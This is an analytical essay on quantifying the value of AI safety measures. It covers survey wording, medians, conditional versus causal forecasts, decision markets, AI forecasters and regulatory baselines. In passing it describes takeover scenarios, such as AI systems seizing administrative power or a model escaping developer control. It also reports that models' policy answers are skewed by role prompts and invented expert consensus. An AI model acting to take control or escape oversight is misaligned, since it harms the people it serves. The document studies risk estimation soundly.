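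Experts in the epidemic survey also considered a milder scenario, in which AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus. They estimated that the measures would again bring the risk back close to 0.3%. This result is hard to interpret because it has at least two possible explanations. Experts may have believed that the measures would stop nearly all AI-assisted attacks, however many people attempted one, or they may have taken their unconditional answer as the normal level of risk and assumed that successful measures would restore it.

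### Medians and individual experts

The 0.85 points is a difference between two medians, and it need not resemble the reduction that a typical expert expects. Three invented experts show why:

| | Without the measures | With the measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 0.1% | 1.15 points |
| Expert C | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.2 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.2 points |

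The medians of the first two columns are the same as in the survey and differ by 0.85 points. Yet the median reduction is 0.2 points, and two of the three experts think the measures do little. Expert B's estimate is the median without the measures and expert A's is the median with them, so subtracting one median from the other compares estimates from two different people.

In real answers, the order of the experts from lowest estimate to highest may change less between scenarios than it does here. But it can easily change when experts disagree as widely as they do about epidemics. The median of the experts' own reductions is a safer statistic, and anyone with the individual answers can calculate it.

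### "Pragmatic mitigations" against 24 risks

The Delphi study from the previous section, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covers many more harms and describes the measures much more briefly, with one sentence for each scenario. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep to their existing practices and "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

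The full sentence for business as usual specifies that experts should assume no new AI measures, which the label alone leaves open. It is still unclear how this applies to a company that already strengthens its safeguards with every new model, because the company can't continue that practice and also add nothing.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. These are the average probabilities they gave to a catastrophe for four of the risks:

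| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose abilities, such as deception or weapons design, could cause mass harm, and "competitive dynamics" covers races that lead developers to release unsafe systems. The categories overlap, so adding the reductions together would count some catastrophes twice. For example, the researchers note that a bioweapon made with AI's help could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

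The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. They feared that a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning even specialists wouldn't know. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies, which they say adds noise to the comparison between the scenarios.

The worry about GDP is reasonable, but "noise" understates the problem, because a large panel doesn't average out disagreement about what the question means. Suppose half the experts imagined voluntary testing, which lowers the risk from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 17%, and the other half imagined compulsory licensing, which lowers it to 7%. The average would be 12%, the same as the published figure, but it would describe neither policy, and surveying more experts would only make it more precise.

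The three rounds may have helped, because experts read one another's reasons between September and November 2025. An expert who had pictured voluntary testing might have learned that others had pictured licensing. But even if the experts converged on one interpretation, readers of the results would still need to know which one it was.

The word "cost-effective" causes a different problem, because an effort that failed to reduce the risk would not be cost-effective. The scenario therefore partly stipulates the success that the experts were supposed to judge. An expert who thinks governments usually waste money on such efforts has no obvious way to say so. The estimated risk fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 harms, but the wording gave experts little reason to predict otherwise. The same people also judged both scenarios, which may have widened the gap, as joint prediction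 did in the experiments on pay.

Risks that started high tended to fall furthest. The researchers give three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, measures against them may already be under way, or a high number may have more room to fall. They say their design cannot distinguish between these reasons.

In the table, the estimate for power centralisation started higher than the one for competitive dynamics and fell by less, which suggests that the starting level does not fully explain the size of the fall. But experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163, so the difference between these two risks could come partly from who rated them.

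No risk fell below 5%, even with mitigations. Experts may be that pessimistic, but the answer format could also have raised their estimates. Someone with no idea who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels gives a catastrophe 20%. A partial pull towards 20% in both scenarios would raise the lower estimates and shrink the difference between the scenarios, making the mitigations look weaker than the experts believe. The researchers mention tournament forecasts of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe of about 800 million deaths.

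The researchers did not ask experts which mitigations would work or how feasible they are, and they recommend a separate Delphi study on those questions. The results are best read as how much experts expect sensible efforts in general to help, so a regulator choosing between licensing and testing can't use the 9.5 points as an estimate of what either would achieve.

### An early workshop

Attempts to quantify the effects of AI policies go back at least to 2023. That year, the forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters started from four scenarios for 2030. They identified developments that would make each one more likely and forecast how government policies and agreements between AI companies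 might affect them.

On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". For policies on computer hardware, the workshop compared the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, and the two medians were 51% and 68%. Turning that 17-point difference into a mitigation value would also require estimating how much each extra competitor adds to the risk.

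One group wrote a story to explain how a lasting pause might come about. In it, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the public reaction leads governments to cooperate. An expert who used that story to estimate the value of a pause would be estimating its value in a world where the attack had just happened.

### A six-week delay in training

The most recent estimate concerns a measure that a company has already taken. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A day later, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI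 development, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

That is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The figure is presumably so low because the estimate assumes that research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the AI model they start training in January will benefit from what they have learned since November. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

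The answer also depends on several other features of the two futures, starting with how long the delay lasts. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, so six weeks is a minimum.

Estimates also depend on what else the scenario includes in the measure. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's capabilities to safety work. If the intervention scenario includes this transfer, research also slows down, so the postponement should be longer.

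The effect of a delay also depends on whose capabilities are meant. If a rival would have reached them first, a delay at Anthropic does not change when they first exist anywhere. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing them with the few months that usually separate American AI companies. A delay of that length can put a company well behind its rivals while barely changing when the technology arrives.

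In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the delay was primarily meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Lifland says the comparison is "from a capabilities delay perspective", so the figure of two to three days excludes these benefits.

An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the eventual risk of a catastrophe by two percentage points, spread evenly over the year. Two and a half days would then be worth about 0.014 points. If better security also lowered the risk by a tenth of a point, a headline figure in days would leave out almost nine tenths of the total benefit.

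Amodei also says no security or safety incident prompted the delay, so an expert who believes him need not treat the delay as a sign of hidden danger.

### Waiting periods and the choice of endpoint

The same group's modelling gives much larger numbers for a different measure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits on AI's role in improving AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the AI Futures Project's model to the proposal. The table combines their results for superintelligence with Lifland's for two earlier milestones:

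| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

A two-week wait achieves more than a six-week delay in pretraining because the wait applies to each successive model, while the delay happens only once. The waits add up, so their effect is larger for later milestones. An advocate would therefore quote the effect on superintelligence, and a critic would quote the smaller effect on automated research.

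Lifland describes the assumptions behind the 60-to-90-day figures as generous. The modelled rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Under Amodei's proposal, a company might avoid some of the waiting by improving its models in small steps.

The word "only" in Gould and Bostock's title reflects a comparison with Amodei's hope that pacing could add an extra year or two. They could have described the same result by writing that every day of waiting produces two days of delay, which makes waiting sound more worthwhile.

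Directly limiting research has a larger estimated effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI) by a year. The contrast with the two to three days estimated for the pretraining delay fits the idea that the pretraining delay has little effect because research continues. Both estimates come from the same group, so the contrast isn't independent confirmation.

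### What only randomised wording could show

Experts in the epidemic survey estimated that the measures would remove 68% of the risk. Experts in the Delphi study estimated that mitigations would remove 43% of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. The studies used different experts, harms, time periods, answer formats and wording, and any of these could explain the gap. The published figures are not enough to isolate the effect of wording, or to conclude that specific safeguards against epidemics work better than general efforts against a wider set of threats.

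To find out, organisers would have to divide one panel at random and give each half a different description. In the epidemic survey, half the experts could read about safeguards with closed weights and half about safeguards with no mention of closed weights. The difference between their estimates would show how much that detail matters to experts, which is useful to know, but it would reflect a difference in specification. To find a wording artifact, both descriptions would have to specify the same measures. For example, both halves could read the same list, described as "pragmatic and cost-effective" in only one version.

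The AI Futures Project can rerun its model with different assumptions to show how much the answer depends on each one. But this does not show whether the people who chose the model's inputs would have chosen different ones if someone had described the delay differently.

With a small panel, such an experiment could reliably detect only large differences between wordings. If experts' estimates of the relative risk reduction had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, two groups of 23 experts, drawn from the 46, would be enough to detect a difference of at least about 20 points. Detecting a 10-point difference, which could easily change which measure a funder chooses, would take about a hundred experts for each wording.

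## Conditional forecasts from forecasters, markets and AI systems

Forecasters usually get a short question of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" rather than a full description of two futures. These questions are easy to write, and people, betting markets and AI systems can all answer them. If X happens, the organisers can score the answers. But the answers are conditional forecasts, and somebody deciding whether to bring X about needs a causal one.

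### Two kinds of warning shot

A *warning shot* is an early AI disaster that is bad enough to frighten people but doesn't destroy civilisation. It could raise an expert's estimate of later risk by showing that AI is dangerous, or lower it by prompting governments to act. In two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts worried about AI estimated how different warning shots would change the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100.

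McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, described a scenario in which AI systems take over administrative power. An event would qualify if, by 2030, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Similar limits on movement, internet access, housing or jobs would also qualify. Experts gave such an event a 37% chance on average and said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 1.9. The whole expert group's average estimate of that risk was 17%, so the event would raise it to about 32%.

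*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, instead used a scenario of mass deaths or damage. By 2030, AI would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and then kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage within the next three years. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 experts worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Participants answered this question twice, once in about ten minutes and once after working on it for about an hour.

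| Warning shot by 2030 | Worried experts | Risk if it happens | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over administrative power | 5 | 32% | 17% overall |
| Mass deaths or damage, ten-minute answer | 8 | 37% | 23% if it does not happen |
| Mass deaths or damage, one-hour answer | 7 | 17% | 23% if it does not happen |

The first row comes from averages and the others from medians.

Whether experts seem to expect society to learn from mass deaths but not from a loss of rights depends on which version of the answers about deaths is used. The ten-minute answers about deaths point the same way as the answers about administrative power. Comparing only the first and last rows would suggest a contrast, which is plausible because people who cannot vote or go online are badly placed to respond.

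Only four to six experts answered each question in the study by McCaslin and colleagues, and one of the five in the first row, who thought the event unlikely, tripled their estimate of the risk. The studies also defined the final disaster differently. McCaslin and colleagues asked about a world population below 5,000, while Rosenberg and colleagues also counted an economic or population collapse lasting a million years.

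The 17% in the comparison column is an unconditional forecast, so it already allows for a 37% chance of the warning shot. If an expert put the unconditional risk at 17%, the chance of a warning shot at 37% and the risk given a warning shot at 32%, the implied risk without one would be only 8%. The risk with a warning shot would then be four times the risk without one, but less than twice the unconditional forecast.

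The description of the event was the same in the second and third rows, so it can't explain the reversal between them. Differences in who answered may explain some of it. After ten minutes, six of the eight worried experts said the disasters would raise their estimate and two said they would lower it. After an hour, three of seven said "raise" and four said "lower", and their estimates of the risk ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened moved the other way, from 0.32% in the quick version to 1.3% in the slow one. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the worried group's change as a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts of this kind are robust.

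### What forecasters read into a condition

Participants in that study estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively" for each of more than thirty possible events. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could read this as a question about the event's own effect or about everything the event would reveal about the world. Judging by their written reasons, most read it the second way.

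Several of the events were policies. These are the worried group's median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause in AI research for six months | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| US rule requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| US adopts at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies | 36% | 18% | 28% |

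A world whose governments had agreed on a pause and enforced it would probably be better at handling AI in other ways too, so some of the 13-percentage-point difference in the first row would be due to those governments rather than to the pause itself.

Nor does the second row show that testing is useless. A useful measure can leave a conditional forecast unchanged if governments adopt it slightly more often in dangerous times. In the earlier example of a law that cuts the risk by a quarter, suppose the legislature passes it 9% of the time after a shock and 5% of the time otherwise. The risk is then 7.5% in futures with the law and 7.5% in futures without it. (The experts may simply have thought that testing does little. The medians fit either story.)

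Rosenberg and colleagues asked each person for the overall risk, the chance of an event and the risk if the event happened, then calculated the risk if it didn't happen. This also let them catch contradictions. For example, someone who gives the event a 10% chance, and a catastrophe after it a 50% chance, can't put the overall risk at 1%, because the first two answers imply a risk of at least 5%. They dropped 13 of 647 sets of answers for contradictions or implausible implied values, which is few for such an awkward task.

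A single clause in a definition can change what a condition implies about the risk. One question concerned "transformative" economic growth, meaning a year by 2070 in which world output exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four saw no difference. One worried expert put the risk at 60% with the growth and 14% without, reasoning that useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Another put it at 1% with the growth and 20% without. This expert had noticed that the definition excluded production by AI outside human control, so growth that met it would mean humans had built very powerful AI and kept control of it. Anyone who missed that exclusion was estimating the risk in a more dangerous scenario.

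People may also misjudge how they would react to a policy. The worried experts often expected policies to change their estimates only slightly. Yet three of them lowered their overall estimates during the project, one from 60% to 30%, and cited growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public. This fits the experiments in which people changed their views less when they supposed something was true than when they learned it was. Another possible explanation is that the experts learned more from the news of spring 2023 than they would have from any one policy in the survey.

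### Bets that the market refunds

In a prediction market, traders bet money on conditional forecasts. For a safety law, the market would run two contracts. One pays $1 if the law passes and the harm follows, and refunds traders if the law does not pass. The other pays $1 if the harm occurs without the law, and refunds traders if the law passes. If traders are well informed, each contract's price in cents roughly matches the conditional forecast in per cent.

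In the example of the legislature that acts mostly after shocks, the contracts would trade at about 17 cents with the law and 6 cents without it. The law cuts the risk by a quarter, but someone who read the price gap as its effect would conclude that it nearly triples the risk.

Better traders would not close the gap, because the market rewards correct conditional forecasts and a trader who bets on a causal one can expect to lose money. Suppose a trader knows that the risk would be 5.7% if somebody imposed the law, and tries to correct the 17-cent price by selling contracts at 10 cents. The bet stands only if the legislature passes the law in its usual way, which is mostly after a shock. The harm happens in 17% of those cases, so the trader loses about 7 cents on average on each contract that stands.

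Refunds cause a separate problem for unlikely policies. If a law has a 2% chance of passing, a trader who spots a 10-cent error can expect to earn only a fifth of a cent per contract, and their money is tied up in the meantime. Few people will do much research for so small a return. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cites refunds and the greater popularity of sports betting as reasons why prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions.

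### Letting the market decide

In a *decision market*, somebody also promises to act on the prices. In a 2022 essay, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued against reading such prices as causal effects. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long proposed that governments use decision markets to choose policies, defends them.

Hanson replies that the prices mislead when the people making the decision have information that the traders lack, and that organisers can reduce the problem by letting insiders trade or by making their information public. The shock example supports this, because the price gap equals the law's value when everybody knows whether there has been a shock. If there has been one, the contracts trade at 30 cents with the law and 40 cents without it, a gap of 10 cents. If there has not, they trade at 3 and 4 cents, a gap of 1 cent.

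So a market can give a causal answer if it stays open until the moment of decision and its traders know everything the legislature knows. Those conditions are hard to meet for a market on DNA screening or AI, because security services and AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have good reasons to keep it private. A funder planning two years ahead also needs the answer before anyone knows whether there will be a shock, when the prices are still 17 and 6 cents.

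Using the prices to make decisions can also weaken traders' incentive to correct them. Suppose a funder will choose whichever of two projects has the higher price for success, with project A at 60 cents and project B at 55. A trader who learns that A should be at only 50 could sell it down to that price. But the funder would then choose B and the market would refund every bet on A, so the trader would earn nothing for a correction that changed the funder's decision.

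Randomising some decisions is the cleanest fix, because a lottery doesn't depend on shocks, but it works only if the market counts just the bets on those decisions. Suppose a lottery with even odds settles 5% of decisions about the law and the legislature settles the rest. If all bets count, the prices are still about 15 and 6 cents, because the law still passes far more often after a shock than at other times. If the market refunds every bet except those in the lottery cases, the prices become the correct 5.7 and 7.6 cents.

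The drawbacks of deciding some cases by lottery are that nearly all bets end in refunds and that somebody must occasionally act on the result even if it looks foolish. Congress will not decide on a pause in AI training this way, but a foundation with two hundred similar applications could probably decide ten of them at random.

Dynomight's other remedies were to get the causal structure right, wait for a natural experiment, use the timing of events and control for common causes. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch considers all of these fixes partial. It worries more that users will believe a forecast is causal when it isn't.

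### A 62% chance of disaster if training pauses

FutureSearch illustrates the danger with a forecast by Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic. Opus 5 estimated the chance of an event, caused primarily by AI, that does more than $1 billion in damage. It put that chance at about 62% if US legislation paused the training of frontier AI before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not.

Opus 5 gave an AI pause only a 1.5% chance. It reasoned that Congress and the president opposed such measures, so a pause within weeks would mean that "something snapped the political system". The most likely cause was a shock that would also bring the damage. A policymaker could easily misread the forecast and conclude that pausing AI makes a disaster eight times as likely. FutureSearch thinks the conditional forecast was well reasoned and blames the question.

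The worried experts of 2023 also answered a question about a pause, but they associated it with less risk, while Opus 5 associated it with more. Both answers could be right. The experts were asked about an international pause by 2030, which left time for governments to reach an agreement through ordinary politics. Opus 5's deadline was so close that only an emergency could bring about a pause in time. The harms also differed greatly, since the experts were asked about an existential catastrophe by 2100 and Opus 5 about a billion-dollar accident. Still, the difference in deadlines alone could reverse the association between a pause and risk, without any difference in how well a pause works.

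A policymaker can learn almost nothing from the forecast about the effect of a pause, because these numbers are consistent both with a pause that prevented half of all AI disasters and with one that prevented none.

### Asking as if advising the decision maker

FutureSearch's remedy is a type of question it calls a *decision forecast*. The user names an outcome and the options being considered, such as giving an organisation nothing, $100 or $1,000. FutureSearch then adds a standard paragraph of instructions to the prompt. The AI forecaster should imagine that it is "in the room with the decision maker" and will influence a choice that is coming soon. It should forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical, accounting for everything that follows from the choice and for how other people would realistically react.

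This wording sensibly assumes an adviser in the room who already knows what the world is like, so the choice doesn't reveal a hidden shock. It also lets others react, as people ordinarily assume when they read a counterfactual. For example, if a public grant would attract other funders, their money counts as part of its effect. FutureSearch also notes that even a causal question about a donation has several versions. If the donation is anonymous, the question should specify that, because an anonymous gift sends no signal to other funders.

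According to FutureSearch, the method depends on four assumptions:

- One specific person or body decides. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about what would make its members agree.
- The decider supplies the context, such as the full grant application.
- The decision comes soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to guess how the world will change first, and those changes may influence the choice.
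- The decision is hard to undo. If Congress can pass next month what it rejects this month, "no law" may only mean "a slightly later law".

Grants meet these conditions fairly well, which is why FutureSearch recommends the method for grantmaking. A training pause imposed by law does not, because hundreds of legislators and a president would have to agree, some of them would have seen secret briefings, and a later Congress could repeal the law. Most laws would fail the conditions too. FutureSearch acknowledges that it "didn't fix this example" and gives no decision forecast for the pause. Anthropic's delay in training its next model comes closer to meeting the conditions, since one company made the choice, although the company can extend the delay.

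FutureSearch sells these forecasts, and its evidence that they are causal is thin. It has a track record on ordinary questions and reports that the AI's reasoning under the new wording looks as good as a great human adviser's, but it does not compare decision forecasts with measured effects. A persuasive explanation could still come with a number that is three times too large, as the public's forecasts about higher pay were. FutureSearch's claim that the default wording has effectively removed the risk of a misleading correlation therefore goes beyond its evidence. A fair test would compare its forecasts with the unpublished results of randomised trials.

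FutureSearch still offers ordinary conditional forecasts, and its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users to choose a decision forecast when they control the condition. Otherwise, the system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition together, so that the two answers stay consistent. People who saw both options at once exaggerated the difference between them. Nobody has shown whether AI systems make the same error, but this is easy to test because two runs of a model need not share any memory. A researcher could ask for each scenario separately hundreds of times, which no panel of biosecurity experts could do.

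According to the same guide, two nearly identical answers show that the condition does not bear on the outcome. That is true if the user only wants to predict the outcome, but the condition can still have a causal effect on it, as with the law that cut the risk by a quarter even though both forecasts were 7.5%.

### Checking AI systems against a game

AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they may not handle conditional questions equally well. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. They did not seem to fully understand such questions.

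Newer models may do better. The specialists Alexander spoke to expected steady improvement rather than a sudden jump. In November 2026, they thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they would not guess how these systems compared with an average smart person. The institute expected to have a better measurement within a few months.

They were not enthusiastic about simply telling a model to answer the causal question, which is roughly FutureSearch's approach. They pointed out that one can build a causal forecast from many conditional ones by adjusting for background factors, as in the example of the shock and the law. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask a person for a forecast for each one, but an AI system can produce them easily.

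The arithmetic is sound, but someone still has to choose the factors. If the list omits a cause of both the law and the harm, the final figure can be wrong even if all 1,024 answers are accurate. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no study showing how well it works.

Such a study needs a world where both futures can happen. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A researcher can save a game and play from that point many times to see how often each outcome occurs, then reload the save, change one thing and play again.

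In a game where players mostly build walls around cities that an enemy is about to attack, a researcher who only watches may see cities with walls fall more often than cities without them. If the researcher reloads the game and adds walls to a city regardless of the threat, that city will fall less often. The first result is the correct answer to a conditional question and the second to a causal one, so a forecaster who confuses the two questions will score badly on one of them.

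Alexander reports no results from these experiments. Because a game has fixed rules, a good score would not prove that a model can forecast bioterrorism. But if a model is much less accurate on causal questions than on ordinary ones in the game, it may show a similar gap on questions about the real world.

### A dashboard of catastrophic risks

The institute is already publishing AI forecasts of catastrophe while those results are pending. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes its dashboard, which launched on 11 September 2026 and runs every week. At launch it used four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard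 reports the median.

The institute had put a similar question to its expert panel a few months earlier, about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| Catastrophe by | AI models, September 2026 | Expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

A measure that halved the risk by 2050 would be worth three percentage points on the models' figures and one point on the experts'. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so a funder who relied on GPT-6 Astra could value the same measure five times as highly as one who relied on Opus 5.

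The dashboard's thresholds for smaller disasters combine several kinds of harm. An event can reach one threshold with either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Anyone who treats a forecast for such a threshold as a forecast of deaths will overestimate the number of lives a measure could save.

The dashboard also gives conditional forecasts. Each model predicts how the best AI system will score six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results from many AI tests, and then forecasts the risks for higher and lower scores. Assuming a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own prediction, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a risk of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

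The 0.2-point difference does not measure the benefit of a slowdown, because a surprisingly high score could also be a sign of heavier investment or more intense competition between companies, and a law that held down scores might leave both in place. The institute's white paper adds preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, and the institute presents conditional forecasts as a way to study how policies affect risk. They can serve that purpose only if the questions make clear that somebody imposes the policy, or if the models adjust for whatever would have led to it. Otherwise, a strict AI law could look dangerous for the same reason that the training pause did.

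The problem would be more serious if a regulator acted on the estimates. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving AI forecasters read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The forecasters would estimate, for instance, the chance of a biological disaster within a year if a company deploys its model, and a high estimate would trigger regulation.

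A forecaster with access to private information would know much of what the company knows, which partly meets Hanson's condition. But a company usually releases a model only after it has passed the company's safety tests. If the model has not yet taken those tests, "if the company deploys it" implies that it will pass, so the forecast will be lower than the risk of a release that did not depend on the results. If regulators use the rule to block dangerous models, deployment is also evidence that they found this one acceptable. To avoid both effects, the question could ask what would happen if the company released the current version tomorrow.

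### Prompts and the effects of past policies

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) measured how much the wording of a prompt changes AI systems' answers about policies. The study used 40 policies and social changes whose effects researchers had already estimated with credible methods. In one case, a group of daycare centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, after which more parents came late. Four AI models answered questions about each case ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers.

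In 26 of the cases, a model had to say whether the policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The prompt made an enormous difference:

| Prompt | Correct, all 40 cases | Correct, 26 three-way cases |
|---|---|---|
| Work through causes and common causes in a set format | 96% | 94% |
| Think step by step | 96% | 93% |
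| Plain question | 81% | 72% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 69% | 53% |
| Analysts agree that the policy had no effect (invented) | 57% | 34% |

The fall from 72% to 53% comes from the wording, since telling a model that it is an econometrician changes nothing about the policy. About two thirds of the errors under that prompt were answers of "no significant change", and He suspects that the role made the models too cautious. Someone who asks an AI system to value a screening law "as a biosecurity expert" might get an answer closer to zero than if they had asked without assigning a role.

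The invented consensus is different because analysts' opinions would be some evidence if the user's account were accurate. But the models gave it far too much weight, and did barely better than guessing in the three-way cases. A campaigner could exploit this by adding a sentence about expert opinion to a scenario's background.

Asking each question ten times and taking each model's most common answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. A dashboard that ran the same badly worded question every week would have this problem too, and readers might take its steady results as a sign of reliability.

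Accuracy varied widely between models, with GPT-5.2 right 96% of the time across all the prompts and GPT-4.1 only 68%. Companies have since released stronger models, which may be less easily swayed. The task was also easier than valuing a new safety measure, because the studies were well known and probably in the models' training data, and because the models had to give only the direction of each effect. An expert or AI system that values a screening law has to estimate the size of an effect that nobody has measured.

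## How to value an AI safety measure so that wording does not decide the answer

A law might require people outside the developer to examine each frontier model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. If an organisation asked a panel only "How much would mandatory outside testing reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe?", every expert would fill in the details differently. It would do better to describe the future with the law and the future without it, and then test how much the answers still depend on the wording.

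### Describing the law

The organisers first need an outcome. Suppose they choose an event that begins between 2028 and 2030, kills more than 100,000 people anywhere in the world, and would not have happened without a frontier model. They then have to decide what "mandatory outside testing" means:

| Left open | An invented specification |
|---|---|
| Who acts | Congress passes the law, and a federal agency licenses the testers |
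| When | The law takes effect on 1 January 2028, whether or not there has been an incident |
| What it covers | Every model above a set amount of training compute, before its release and before wide use inside the company |
| Enforcement | The agency has 200 technical staff and can fine a company or block a release |
| After a bad result | The company must fix the problem and submit the model again |
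| How others respond | Companies, foreign governments and attackers react as they realistically would |

Some of these choices matter more to one expert than to another. A law that covered only releases would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control before release. An expert who worries mainly about loss of control would value that law much less than one who worries about criminals using public models.

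Under this specification, the experts judge how many dangerous models the testers catch, and they can allow for missed deadlines if they expect them. The phrase "whether or not there has been an incident" guards against confounding, which a decision forecast also tries to do for a single funder.

If the European Union would copy the American law, the copy counts towards the law's value, unless the EU would have passed the same rules anyway, in which case they belong in the baseline.

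### Choosing the baseline

"The law does not pass" is too short a description of the future without the law. Experts who think a US testing rule is likely by 2030, as the worried group did in 2023, may assume that Congress will soon pass another law if it rejects this one.

US agencies have long had to describe what would happen without a regulation they propose. Their main instructions are in Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003 and replaced in November 2023. The White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB to reinstate the 2003 version. OMB rescinded the 2023 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the 2003 instructions apply again.

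Instructions do not guarantee a good baseline. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded agencies' analyses from 2008 to 2010 on how well they described the likely future without federal intervention. The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 rules, four had an unclear baseline or none, and another 15 had one with no supporting evidence.

In its guidance on economic analysis, EPA (2017), the US environmental regulator, allows several baselines when nobody can give a single reasonable description of the world without the regulation. For instance, an agency that doesn't know how many firms obey the existing rules may have to compare the new rule with both full and partial compliance. For AI, one baseline could assume that every leading company keeps a promise to let outsiders test its models, and another that several companies stop. EPA warns against adding baselines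 lightly. Two uncertain facts, each with two possibilities, already produce four baselines, and a small panel can't judge many.

The two versions of Circular A-4 also show how a law's reported benefits can change while the forecast stays the same. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, explains that the 2003 version focuses on benefits to US citizens and residents and reports effects abroad separately, while the 2023 revision gave agencies more scope to count benefits worldwide. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a catastrophe struck every country equally, the domestic benefits of preventing it would be about 4% of the global benefits.

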